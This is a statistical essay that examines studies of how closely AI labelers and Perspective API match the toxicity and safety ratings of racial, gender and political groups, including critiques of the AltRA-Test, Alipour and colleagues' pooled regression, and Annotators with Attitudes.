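$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same conversation. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole dataset, whichever conversations they belong to. For yes-or-no labels, a pair of ratings counts as 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, so $D_e$ is $2p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the ratings are "unsafe". On an ordered scale, larger differences count for more.

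Because α depends on $D_e$, a group can agree more often and still have a lower α. Suppose one group calls 20% of conversations unsafe and pairs of its members disagree 27.5% of the time. Its $D_e$ is 0.32 and its α is 0.14. Another group calls 45% unsafe and pairs of its members disagree 37% of the time, which gives an α of 0.25. This may explain why White raters in DICES agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share who chose the most popular answer, but had the lowest α of any racial group in the results of Omar and colleagues.

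The AltRA-Test runs as follows:

1. Draw conversations at random with replacement.
2. For each one, draw three human ratings and compute α for these human panels.
3. Replace one of the three ratings with the model's label and compute α again.
4. Repeat this 300 times and record the change in α each time.

The test allows a small loss in α of up to $0.1(1-R_h)$, where $R_h$ is the human panels' agreement. A model passes if its change in α plus this allowance is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. This is a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the model is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise.

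Older tests of this kind require the same people to rate every item. The Alternative Annotator Test of 2025 leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person did. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the raters. The Statistical Turing Test, also from 2025, replaces all of one person's ratings with the model's and checks whether agreement stays about the same. The AltRA-Test only needs several ratings per item, so it works on crowdsourced datasets with no rater identities. In simulations with a known correct label, Omar and colleagues found that it recognised better-than-human models more often than the older tests did, while wrongly accepting models at the same rate.

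Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and none passed on the Measuring Hate Speech data. Passing depended more on the dataset than on the model.

### The failures among Latinx raters

On DICES, the researchers used all 123 raters. Four models passed when panels were drawn from the whole pool: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (the Luna and Terra versions) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers tested each model with the prompting technique that worked best for it, which makes passing somewhat easier.

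Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma, a small open-weight model, passed in all of them. Gemini and Terra failed only among Latinx raters, while Luna also failed in two other groups. They conclude that testing by group reveals a misalignment that the pooled test averages out.

Pooling can hide a small group. Latinx raters gave 18% of the ratings, so a panel of three includes about 0.5 Latinx raters on average. In the researchers' simulations, a model that followed only the larger of two groups usually passed.

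But a model can fail a non-inferiority test either because its loss of agreement exceeds the permitted amount or because the data are too noisy to show that it doesn't, so failing doesn't prove misalignment. Omar and colleagues report that the failing results were only slightly below the threshold. For Latinx raters, the permitted loss was 0.075. A rough calculation for yes-or-no labels and 300 conversations gives a standard error of 0.04 for the change in α, which puts the lower confidence limit about 0.07 below the estimate, nearly the whole permitted loss. If that calculation is right, the three models' estimated loss of agreement among Latinx raters was close to zero and well within what the test permits.

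To show misalignment, a researcher would have to find that the loss exceeds the allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions. A result between this limit and the one for passing would be inconclusive, and these failures are probably inconclusive too.

Passing among White raters and failing among Latinx raters isn't evidence of an alignment gap either, because the standard differs between the groups. If the model and the humans use each label equally often, the mixed panel's α is the average over one human pair and two pairs of a human and the model. With $A$ for the chance-corrected agreement between the model and one human, the model's loss stays within the allowance if

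$$\frac{R_h + 2A}{3} > R_h - 0.1(1-R_h), \quad\text{or}\quad A > 1.15R_h - 0.15.$$

| Raters | Human agreement ($R_h$) | Lowest acceptable $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Whole pool | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Black | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Latinx | 0.25 | 0.14 |

These limits ignore the uncertainty, and accounting for it would raise the limit for every group. A model that had an agreement of 0.10 with members of every group would be acceptable for White and Asian raters but not for Black or Latinx raters. Latinx raters have the highest agreement of the 13 groups, so their limit is the strictest. For White raters, a model only has to do slightly better than chance.

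A stricter limit makes sense when a group agrees more, because the group has more of a shared view to lose. But this means the failures may reflect how consistent Latinx raters are more than how far the models are from them. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a random model can start to pass when agreement falls below 0.1. By that rule, only five of the 13 groups qualify, and a pass among White raters means little.

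All three models failed in the same group, which is the strongest evidence for the researchers' reading. If the failures were unrelated, they would probably be scattered over the 13 groups. But each model's result depends on the same 22 people, the same conversations and the same strict limit, so the failures aren't independent.

Requiring a pass in every group also makes failure more likely. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would pass them all only 51% of the time. Each person belongs to four groups, so the tests aren't independent and the actual chance would probably be higher. Omar and colleagues warn that the chance of passing in every group falls as the number of groups grows.

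### The people behind the ratings

The AltRA-Test doesn't use rater identities, so it works on many datasets, but it also can't account for which people were chosen as raters. Each repetition draws a new set of ratings from the same 22 Latinx raters, so an unusual rater among them affects every repetition.

If the chance of matching the model varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average for 22 people has a standard error of 0.021. If agreement among the humans stayed the same, this sampling error could move the mixed panel's α by up to about 0.06 in either direction, nearly as much as the permitted loss. Because the results are so close to the threshold, a different 22 Latinx raters could have turned the failures into passes, and different raters in other groups could have turned their passes into failures.

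The test also adds unnecessary noise by using only three ratings per conversation at a time, or 900 of the 6,600 that the Latinx raters gave to 300 conversations. So its uncertainty is too small in one respect and too large in another, and it's hard to say which error is bigger.

DICES identifies individual raters, which allows a better analysis. A researcher could, for example, compute how often each Latinx rater agrees with the model and with the other Latinx raters, then average the differences. Repeating this for White raters and resampling both raters and conversations would give an interval for the gap between the groups. The older Alternative Annotator Test could also help, because it gives a result for each rater. But if a model won against 11 of the 22 Latinx raters, the 95% interval for its win rate among Latinx people would still run from roughly 30% to 70%.

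### When a model estimates a group better than a few people do

All these comparisons use human ratings as the standard for testing the model. But when a group has very few raters, their average rating can be a poor guide to what the group thinks. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat both people and models as ways of estimating a group's true average.

They used 120 online comments, each with toxicity judgments from at least 50 members of a gender group. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic, and compared the answers with the group's actual share. For $k$ estimates from the same kind of source, the expected squared error is

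$$\text{bias}^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k},$$

where $V$ is the variance of single estimates around their own average and $\gamma$ is how strongly their errors correlate. More estimates reduce only the last term. The ratings of randomly chosen group members have no bias as an estimate of the group's average and no shared error, but $V$ is large because each answer is simply yes or no. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so almost all its error is bias.

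For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. This is a lower standard than it sounds. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's ratings is typically off by 23 percentage points, so a model can be that far off and still be as accurate as they are. Averaging 20 women's ratings reduces the typical error to 10 points, but asking the model again wouldn't remove its bias.

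So a model's estimate could well be better than the ratings of one or two Black raters in POPQUORN, but this is less likely for the groups of 20 or more in DICES. The models were told which group to estimate, so the result doesn't show whose views a model reproduces under default prompting.

Amin and colleagues also tested an open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, on DICES. Its error rose as they narrowed the group, for example from college graduates to Black women with degrees. They take this as a sign that models know less about specific groups, but part of the increase comes from narrower groups having fewer raters. The error is measured against the average of a group's raters, which is noisier when there are fewer of them. Even a model that knew every group's true share would have a squared error of about 0.007 against 25 raters and 0.035 against five. The finding that errors were generally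 larger for less common races is more convincing, because the quotas gave most of the racial groups similar numbers of raters.

If groups mostly agree, a model can also get a low error by predicting the general public's view every time, without knowing anything about a particular group. Amin and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well models predict the difference between two groups' ratings of each comment. For the difference between men and non-binary people, human estimates were significantly better than those of most models. The researchers recommend human raters for rare or very specific groups, and for decisions in which the people affected should have a say regardless of the statistical results.

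Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had rated a DICES conversation as more unsafe. Its answers were practically unrelated to the observed differences between White raters and Black, Asian or Latinx raters. But with about 24 raters per group, those differences would have a sampling error of around 12 percentage points. If the true gap between two groups varied by five points across conversations, even a perfect predictor of that gap would reach a correlation of only about 0.38 with the observed differences.

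## Five datasets in one regression: difficulty, sensitivity and agreement within groups

In most datasets, unlike DICES, each person rates only some of the texts, so one group may get harder texts than another or happen to include a few very strict raters. Besides correlating models with groups, Alipour and colleagues tried to account for this by pooling the ratings from five datasets in one regression that adjusts for how disputed a text is, how strict a rater is, and how far a rater's ratings are from the rest of their group's.

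### The pooled ratings

| Dataset | Ratings | Share | Raters | Ratings per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,349 | 50% | 280 | 2.5 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 41% | 7,725 | 2.3 |
| POPQUORN comments | 12,088 | 6% | 243 | 8.1 |
| NLPositionality hate speech posts | 4,417 | 2% | 412 | 14.8 |
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 2% | 177 | 5.3 |

In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, raters said whether each online post could offend anyone. Together, this corpus and Measuring Hate Speech supply about 91% of the 219,359 ratings in the regression.

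The regression treats each rating as one observation. The outcome is 1 if the model chose the same label as the rater and 0 if it didn't. The main table doesn't name the model, but its figures match those for GPT-4o mini in the appendix. Overall, GPT-4o mini matched about 61% of the ratings.

### Three possible confounders

Difficulty measures how much a text's raters disagreed. If $p(x)$ is the share of raters who chose answer $x$ and $K$ is the number of possible answers, then

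$$\text{difficulty} = -\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{1/K} = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) - \ln K.$$

Difficulty is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence of the raters' answers from an even split. Within a dataset, it is the label entropy that Brown and colleagues used, shifted by a constant and rescaled. With three possible answers, difficulty is −1.10 when two raters agree and −0.41 when they don't. Difficulty would create an alignment gap if one group received more disputed texts than another.

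*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives separate evidence that some texts are harder than others. Crowd workers labelled the ten texts on which language models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels, the chance that two randomly drawn labels differ, was 14 percentage points higher for the second set.

Sensitivity is a rater's rank among the raters of the same text, with the harshest rating ranked highest. The same person can therefore rank highest on one text and lowest on another. Alipour and colleagues expected models trained to discourage offensive content to match harsher raters more often. If so, a group could seem closer to the model because a few harsh members rated many of the texts.

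Within-group agreement is the negative distance between a person's rating $x_{ij}$ and the average rating $\bar x_{ig}$ that their group gave the same text:

$$\text{agreement} = -\,|x_{ij} - \bar x_{ig}|.$$

Alipour and colleagues compute this once for the rater's ethnicity and once for gender. When members of a group disagree more with each other, any single label can match only a smaller share of them, so they will tend to match the model less often.

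### The two models

Both regressions include gender, ethnicity and the dataset. The second adds the three factors above and a control for the offensiveness label. Men and White raters are the comparison groups. The third column gives the first model's coefficients in approximate percentage points.

| | First model | Second model | First model, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.021 | −0.036 | −0.5 |
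| Asian | −0.175 | −0.127 | −4.2 |
| Black | −0.071 | −0.118 | −1.7 |
| Hispanic | 0.049 | −0.045 | +1.2 |
| Difficulty | | −1.747 | |
| Sensitivity | | 0.499 | |
| Agreement, ethnicity | | 0.251 | |
| Agreement, gender | | 0.208 | |
| Label | | 1.788 | |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.015 | 0.213 | |

By the paper's tests, every coefficient is statistically significant except the one for Hispanic raters in the second model.

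A pseudo-R² measures how much better a regression fits than a model that predicts the same match rate for every rating, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for perfect prediction. Alipour and colleagues call the first model "demographic-only", but its terms for the five datasets account for nearly all of its pseudo-R² of 0.015. The published coefficients imply that race and gender contribute less than 0.001. The dataset terms matter more because POPQUORN and Annotators with Attitudes use five-point scales, on which exact matches are rarer.

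Alipour and colleagues correctly conclude that the added factors explain more of the variation in alignment than demographic traits do, but a low pseudo-R² doesn't rule out a large gap for a small group. Black raters gave about 7% of the ratings. If the model matched 51% of their ratings and 61% of everyone else's, including race would raise the pseudo-R² by only about 0.002.

Comparing the coefficients with each other is also risky. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) describes the "Table 2 fallacy", the mistake of reading all the coefficients in one regression as comparable effects. A set of adjustments that is right for one variable can be wrong for another.

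### Coefficients that grow without confounding

The coefficients for women and Black raters moved further from zero in the second model. Alipour and colleagues take this as evidence that the added factors don't fully explain the demographic gaps. But logistic coefficients can also grow simply because the model includes another variable that predicts the outcome. According to *Making apples from oranges*, adding such a variable changes a treatment's odds ratio even in an ideal randomised trial with no confounding.

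The intercept gives a rough idea of the effect here. Because the variables are centred, the intercept is the log-odds of a match for an average rating. It rose from 0.439 to 0.545, or by 24%, and the coefficients for the two largest datasets rose by 25% and 27%. Dividing the second model's coefficients by 1.25 makes them more comparable with the first model's:

| | First model | Second model, rescaled |
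|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.021 | −0.029 |
| Asian | −0.175 | −0.102 |
| Black | −0.071 | −0.094 |
| Hispanic | 0.049 | −0.036 |

About half of the growth in the coefficient for Black raters disappears. The smaller gap for Asian raters and the change of sign for Hispanic raters remain, so the adjustment did change the results for those groups. A researcher could avoid the rescaling by comparing predicted match rates, in percentage points, from the two models.

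### The reversal for men and women

The regression shows closer agreement with men, but the correlations with group means are higher for women in four of the five datasets. For GPT-4o mini, they are 0.01 to 0.04 higher for women in those four, and 0.03 higher for men in the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

The regression has one coefficient for women across all five datasets, so larger datasets count for more. Weighting the correlations similarly changes their order too. The table shows women's correlation minus men's, averaged first with equal weight for each dataset and then with weight proportional to its number of ratings.

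| Labeler | Equal weights | Weighted by ratings | Regression, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.021 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.018 | −0.004 | −0.032 |
| Solar | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.026 |

For GPT-4o mini and Gemini, the weights put men ahead even without a change of score. Solar's weighted gap is almost zero, and its regression favours women before the adjustment. Switching to exact matches may still matter, but it isn't needed to explain the reversal.

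Neither order is strong evidence about men and women in general. In the first model, GPT-4o mini matched women's ratings only half a percentage point less often than men's. The published significance levels are about what we'd get by treating all 219,359 ratings as independent, but half of the ratings come from the 280 people in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, who gave about 390 each. If match rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the calculations for DICES, the 95% margin for the gender gap is a little over one point, which is more than twice the gap itself.

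### Asian and Black raters

GPT-4o mini's correlation is lower with Black raters than with Asian raters in three of the four datasets that include both groups. But Asian raters have the most negative coefficient in both regression models, although in the second it is nearly equal to the coefficient for Black raters.

Weighting explains only part of this. If we average each group's gap from White raters over the datasets, weighting each dataset by the group's number of ratings in it, the correlation is about 0.10 lower for Black raters and 0.09 lower for Asian raters, so the gap is still slightly larger for Black raters.

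The rest probably comes from the score, because a constant difference in severity lowers exact agreement but not correlation. The Asian coefficient shrank when the regression accounted for sensitivity and the offensiveness label, as we'd expect if Asian raters gave milder ratings than the model. Separate average ratings for each group and dataset would test this directly.

### Measures built from two or three ratings

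The two largest datasets have fewer than three ratings per text, which is a serious problem for the difficulty adjustment. A text with only one rating gets the lowest possible difficulty, because no other rater could disagree. If two White raters call a comment harmless and a Black rater calls it offensive, the comment counts as difficult because of the Black rater's answer. If a model also labels the comment harmless, the regression can attribute its mismatch with the Black rater to difficulty, even though the mismatch reflects a disagreement between groups.

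Within-group agreement has a worse flaw. A rater who is the only member of their group on a text is also the group's average, so their agreement is perfect by definition. The regression must have included such ratings, because both models have the same number of observations. Suppose three raters were assigned to each text regardless of race. A Black rater would be the only Black rater on about 83% of the texts they rated in Measuring Hate Speech and 92% in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, while a White rater would be the only White rater on about 3% in either dataset.

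Most Black raters therefore get the highest possible agreement score for ethnicity regardless of how they label, while White raters usually have other White raters to disagree with. The regression predicts that people with high agreement will match the model more often. When Black raters don't, their coefficient becomes more negative. This could explain some of the growth in that coefficient, but the Asian coefficient moved the other way, so other factors must matter too.

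Small panels are common in this field. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) says its authors know of no dataset other than DICES that has many raters per item.

### What to adjust for

Even with perfect measures, some of these factors may not belong in the regression. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) explains the usual rule with a survey of exercise and blood sugar. Age may affect both, so it is a confounder and the analysis should hold it fixed. But exercise may lower blood sugar partly by reducing obesity. Obesity is then a mediator, a step through which exercise has its effect, and holding it fixed removes part of that effect. In the survey, active people's blood sugar readings were 1.7 units lower after adjusting for age, sex and education, and 1.5 units lower after adjusting for obesity as well.

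It makes sense to hold the texts each group received fixed, even though they aren't a confounder in this strict sense, since a set of comments can't cause anyone's race. We want to know how a model compares with two groups on the same texts, and which texts each group received is an accident of how researchers collected the data.

Sensitivity, by contrast, is part of how the groups differ if people in one group take offence more readily because of their experiences as members of that group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* links splits in toxicity and hate speech ratings to raters' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that heightened concern for Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women in the United States may lead outsiders to overestimate the harm in posts about them. Which group is more sensitive can therefore depend on whom a text targets.

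An invented example shows how the two kinds of adjustment differ. A model matches 90% of all ratings on clear comments. On borderline comments, it usually answers "offensive", so it matches 80% of strict raters' ratings and 40% of lenient raters' ratings. In group A, 75% of raters are strict, and 80% of the comments the group rated are clear. In group B, 25% of raters are strict, and half of the comments are clear.

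| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as collected | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| Half clear, half borderline comments | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Same comments, half of each group strict | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The first adjustment removes six points of the gap, which come from the comments each group happened to receive. The remaining ten points are a real difference between the groups, because the model applies a strict standard to borderline comments and more annotators in group A share that standard. The second adjustment removes this difference too. Reporting that the gap "disappears after controlling for sensitivity" would mislead a forum that wants to know whose judgments the labeler reproduces.

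The last row is still useful. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) describes when a race coefficient can show how much inequality would remain if another factor were equal across groups. Here, no gap would remain if the groups were equally strict, so changing the model's cut-off could shift its agreement from one group to the other. If a gap remained, the groups would also differ about which comments are offensive, and changing the cut-off wouldn't resolve that.

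Within-group agreement is harder to classify. It is useful to know how much of a gap comes from the groups' different ceilings, but disagreement among members is also part of the group's views. Changes in the coefficients don't show how to classify it because, as Ho points out, a coefficient may shrink whether the added variable is a confounder, a mediator or neither.

### The rater's own label

The last control has the largest coefficient, at 1.788. The paper describes it as the document's offensiveness label in the methods section, but as the annotator's label in the note to the regression table. The code is public, so a reader could check which description is correct.

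If the control is the annotator's label, it is part of the outcome, because a match depends only on that label and the model's. For a program that answers "offensive" to everything, the annotator's label would predict every match and the pseudo-R² would be 1, although we would have learned nothing about the texts or the annotators. Some of the increase from 0.015 to 0.213 may therefore reflect only how often GPT-4o mini answers "offensive".

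This control also changes what the regression measures. With yes-or-no labels, it would compare how often the model agrees with raters from each group who gave the same answer. In the accuracy example for toxicity labels, a model scored 75% with one group and 66% with another only because the first group called more posts toxic. This regression would find no gap between the two groups.

Using the document's label would reduce the problem but not remove it, since each rating makes up half or a third of the label when a text has only two or three raters.

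A better adjustment would give every text its own baseline, as Sun and colleagues and Schäfer's team did for POPQUORN. This compares people who rated the same text and needs no measure of difficulty. The main regression would leave out sensitivity, within-group agreement and the label. A second regression could add them to explore why a gap exists.

### The gap between Black and White raters

Alipour and colleagues report that models align better with White raters than with Black raters in all five datasets. The 95% intervals for the difference in correlation are below zero for all three models in every dataset when group means are used, but only about eight of the 15 intervals are clearly below zero when majority labels are used.

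Panel size is again part of the reason. In the two largest datasets, a text with raters from both groups typically has about two White raters and one Black rater. GPT-4o mini's correlation with White raters in Measuring Hate Speech is 0.47. If the reliability of a single rating is 0.5, its correlation with an equally aligned group with one rater per text would be about 0.41. Its actual correlation with Black raters is 0.42, so there is no sign of a gap beyond what panel size would produce.

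In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the same calculation gives 0.51 for Black raters, but the observed value is 0.45. Hispanic raters also gave few ratings, yet their correlation is 0.61, so panel size alone doesn't explain the low value for Black raters. The Black raters may be unusual, though. Hardly any were men, and they gave about 4,500 ratings in total, which is what only 11 people would give at the average rate.

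Exact matches avoid the effect of panel size, at least in the first model. The table gives the coefficients for Black raters for all six models the researchers tested. They tested three of these models only on POPQUORN and Annotators with Attitudes.

| Labeler | Datasets | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | −0.071 | −0.118 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | −0.035 | −0.025 (not significant) |
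| Solar | 5 | −0.073 | −0.177 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | −0.262 | −0.288 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 0.203 | 0.063 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.148 | −0.054 (not significant) |

Mistral and Llama matched Black raters more often than White raters, although their ratings correlated more strongly with White raters' ratings in both datasets. The label coefficients show that both models matched high offensiveness ratings more often than low ones, while Claude did the opposite. Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters gave higher ratings on POPQUORN, which may explain the mismatch, because a model that gives high ratings can match Black raters more often even if it ranks the comments less like they do. The advantage for Black raters disappears when the regression controls for the label and sensitivity.

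In the first model, GPT-4o mini's gap for Black raters is 1.7 percentage points. Its 95% margin is about two points, under the same assumption about individual raters as before, so the pooled regression is only weak evidence that GPT-4o mini matches Black raters less often. The 4.2-point gap for Asian raters is larger than its margin of about 2.5 points. Claude's gap for Black raters is also larger, at about six points, and Schäfer and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they compared Claude's ratings with individual raters on POPQUORN. So the study supports lower exact agreement with Black raters for some models, but not for AI labelers in general.

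## Race, politics and beliefs: the Annotators with Attitudes study

The pooled regression by Alipour and colleagues included no measure of what raters believe. If people of different races also tend to hold different political views, an alignment gap between racial groups could really be a gap between liberals and conservatives. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) recorded each rater's race, politics and beliefs, and tested whose ratings an automated toxicity scorer agreed with.

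### Two studies and seven attitude scales

In the first study, 641 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords that don't refer to any group. About 85% of the raters were White and 13% were Black. About 59% were liberal and 29% were conservative.

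The second study was closer to ordinary labeling work. In it, 173 people gave 3,171 ratings of 571 posts. Each post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters. The posts could fall into more than one category, and some contained slurs.

Raters judged how offensive a post was to them, how offensive it could be to anyone, and how racist it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the first two answers into one offensiveness score, so the score partly reflects raters' guesses about what could offend other people.

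The raters also answered questions on seven attitudes: racist beliefs, the harm of hate speech, the freedom to say offensive things, traditionalism, language purism (the belief that there is a correct way to use English), empathy and altruism. The questions on racist beliefs come from the Modern Racism Scale and include how far people agree that "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States." The second study used only one question per attitude.

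### Ratings of the three kinds of post

The table gives correlations from the first study between a rater's attitudes and their average rating of each kind of post. A blank cell means the correlation was not significant.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black, offensive | Anti-Black, racist | African American English, racist | Swearwords, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | |
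| Harm of hate speech | 0.45 | 0.53 | | |
| Freedom to offend | −0.39 | −0.47 | | |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | | |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | | |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | −0.17 | | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

Race made much less difference than racist beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for White raters. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.30. In a sample with this share of Black raters, that is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, so race accounts for about 1% of the variance in these ratings, compared with about 26% for racist beliefs. Women also rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did (d = 0.32).

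Sap and colleagues had expected White raters to find the posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference.

In the second study, raters with stronger racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Race was not significantly associated with any of the ratings, but only about 35 of the raters were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

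Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts and stricter about the other two kinds. A model that rates everything harshly could therefore agree more with liberals on anti-Black posts and more with conservatives on the rest, so its overall score would depend on the mix of posts. The mix may also explain why *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that raters further to the right were more likely to label posts about US elections as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14.

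### Separating race, politics and racist beliefs

The attitudes overlap a lot. In the first study, conservative politics correlated at 0.70 with racist beliefs, so the table can't show which of the two matters. The published correlations do allow a rough check, using the partial correlation of a rating $y$ with a trait $x$ when another trait $z$ stays fixed:

$$r_{yx\cdot z}=\frac{r_{yx}-r_{yz}\,r_{xz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yz}^2)(1-r_{xz}^2)}}.$$

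The correlation between raters' politics and their racism ratings of anti-Black posts shrinks from −0.44 to −0.06 after controlling for racist beliefs. The correlation between racist beliefs and these ratings falls less, from −0.57 to −0.41, after controlling for politics. Two raters with the same racist beliefs but different politics would therefore rate these posts similarly.

With the same formula, the correlation between race and offensiveness ratings falls from 0.10 to practically zero (plus or minus about 0.08) when racist beliefs are held fixed. Holding politics fixed instead would hardly change the correlation, because race and politics were uncorrelated in this sample. Whether a racial difference "disappears" can therefore depend on which attitude is held fixed.

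The result for racist beliefs is strong partly because the scale and the ratings measure some of the same opinions. One of the anti-Black posts plays down anti-Black racism, and one question on the scale is whether discrimination is still a problem. Someone who thinks discrimination is over will probably not find that post very racist.

### Whose ratings Perspective API tracked

Sap and colleagues used Perspective API in October 2021 to score the toxicity of the 571 posts. For each attitude, they split the raters at the average into a high and a low group, correlated Perspective's scores with each group's ratings, and tested the difference between the two correlations. They did the same for politics, gender and race.

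The table lists every difference with a reported p-value below 0.10. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really alike. The numbers are differences in correlation, and the named group has the higher correlation.

| Posts and rating | p below 0.05 | p from 0.05 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black, offensive | None | None |
| Anti-Black, racist | None | High racist beliefs 0.12 |
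| African American English, offensive | Women 0.10, high purism 0.09, low altruism 0.08 | White 0.07 |
| African American English, racist | Women 0.22, high purism 0.14, high traditionalism 0.10, low altruism 0.10 | White 0.08 |
| Slurs and similar words, offensive | High freedom to offend 0.18, high racist beliefs 0.15, high purism 0.11, low altruism 0.11, low empathy 0.10, men 0.10 | Low harm of hate speech 0.10, liberals 0.09 |
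| Slurs and similar words, racist | None | None |
| Swearwords, offensive | None | None |
| Swearwords, racist | None | High traditionalism 0.09, high purism 0.08 |

Sap and colleagues put the most emphasis on their result for anti-Black posts, where Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them (p = 0.056). They suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of these posts much as people high in racist beliefs do. The correlations don't show this, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high or low the scores are overall.

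The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The test divides the difference between the two Fisher-transformed correlations by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of ratings. The 113 anti-Black posts had about 630 ratings. If half came from each group, the ordinary two-sided p-value would be about 0.11, and half of that is almost exactly the published figure. The exact p-values that the paper gives for purism, traditionalism and race also fit a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. A one-sided test is appropriate if the researchers predicted the direction beforehand, but the table reports differences in both directions.

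Of the 80 comparisons, 13 had p-values below 0.05. About eight would be expected by chance if the p-values are one-sided in whichever direction the data pointed. Some of the pattern is probably real, but it's hard to say which part. On posts with slurs, for example, Perspective's scores tracked liberals' ratings slightly more closely than conservatives', but they also tracked the ratings of people high in racist beliefs more closely than those of people low in them. That combination is odd because racist beliefs correlate strongly with conservative politics.

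A narrow range of ratings could also produce the 0.12 difference on anti-Black posts, even if Perspective tracked both groups' views equally well. Suppose that its scores correlate at 0.41 with the average rating of an unlimited panel from either group, and that individual raters differ from their group's average by a standard deviation of 1 point. If the averages of people high in racist beliefs also have a standard deviation of 1 point across posts, the expected correlation with an individual's ratings is 0.29. People low in racist beliefs might rate nearly all these posts as very racist, so that their averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The expected correlation would then fall to 0.18.

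Splitting raters at the average could put people who mostly rejected the statement in the "high" group. Most people in the first study scored low on racist beliefs, and the second study's raters may have been similar. Sap and colleagues call the test a pilot study. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, so the test will soon be mainly of historical interest.

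### A racial gap produced by politics

Attitudes can create an alignment gap between racial groups. Suppose a model matches 80% of liberals' ratings and 60% of conservatives' ratings, whatever the rater's race. If one racial group is 70% liberal and the other is 40% liberal, with the rest of each group conservative, the model will match more of the first group's ratings.

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Share liberal | Everyone |
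|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 74% |
| Group B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 68% |

The model matches $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 60 = 74\%$ of group A's ratings and $0.4 \times 80 + 0.6 \times 60 = 68\%$ of group B's. It seems to favour group A by six percentage points, but there is no gap between the groups among either liberals or conservatives.

### Stratifying, reweighting and multilevel regression

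The table compares the racial groups separately among liberals and among conservatives, which is called stratifying. This method requires no assumptions about how race and politics combine, but it does require enough raters in every cell.

Reweighting gives one overall comparison by making some people's ratings count for more, so that both groups have the same political mix. If the target mix is 55% liberal and 45% conservative, each conservative in group A gets a weight of $0.45/0.30 = 1.5$ and each liberal gets $0.55/0.70 \approx 0.79$. In group B, the weights are 0.75 for conservatives and about 1.38 for liberals. The model then matches 71% of the ratings in each group.

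Weighting makes the estimate for each group less precise. With these weights, 100 raters in group A give about as precise a result as 90 unweighted ones. If only 5% of the group were conservative, each conservative would need a weight of 9, and the 100 raters would be equivalent to only about 23, because five people would carry nearly half of the total weight.

A multilevel regression estimates all the cells together. With $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the model matches rater $j$ on text $i$, it could take the form

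$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 G_j+\beta_2 L_j+\beta_3 G_jL_j+u_j+v_i.$$

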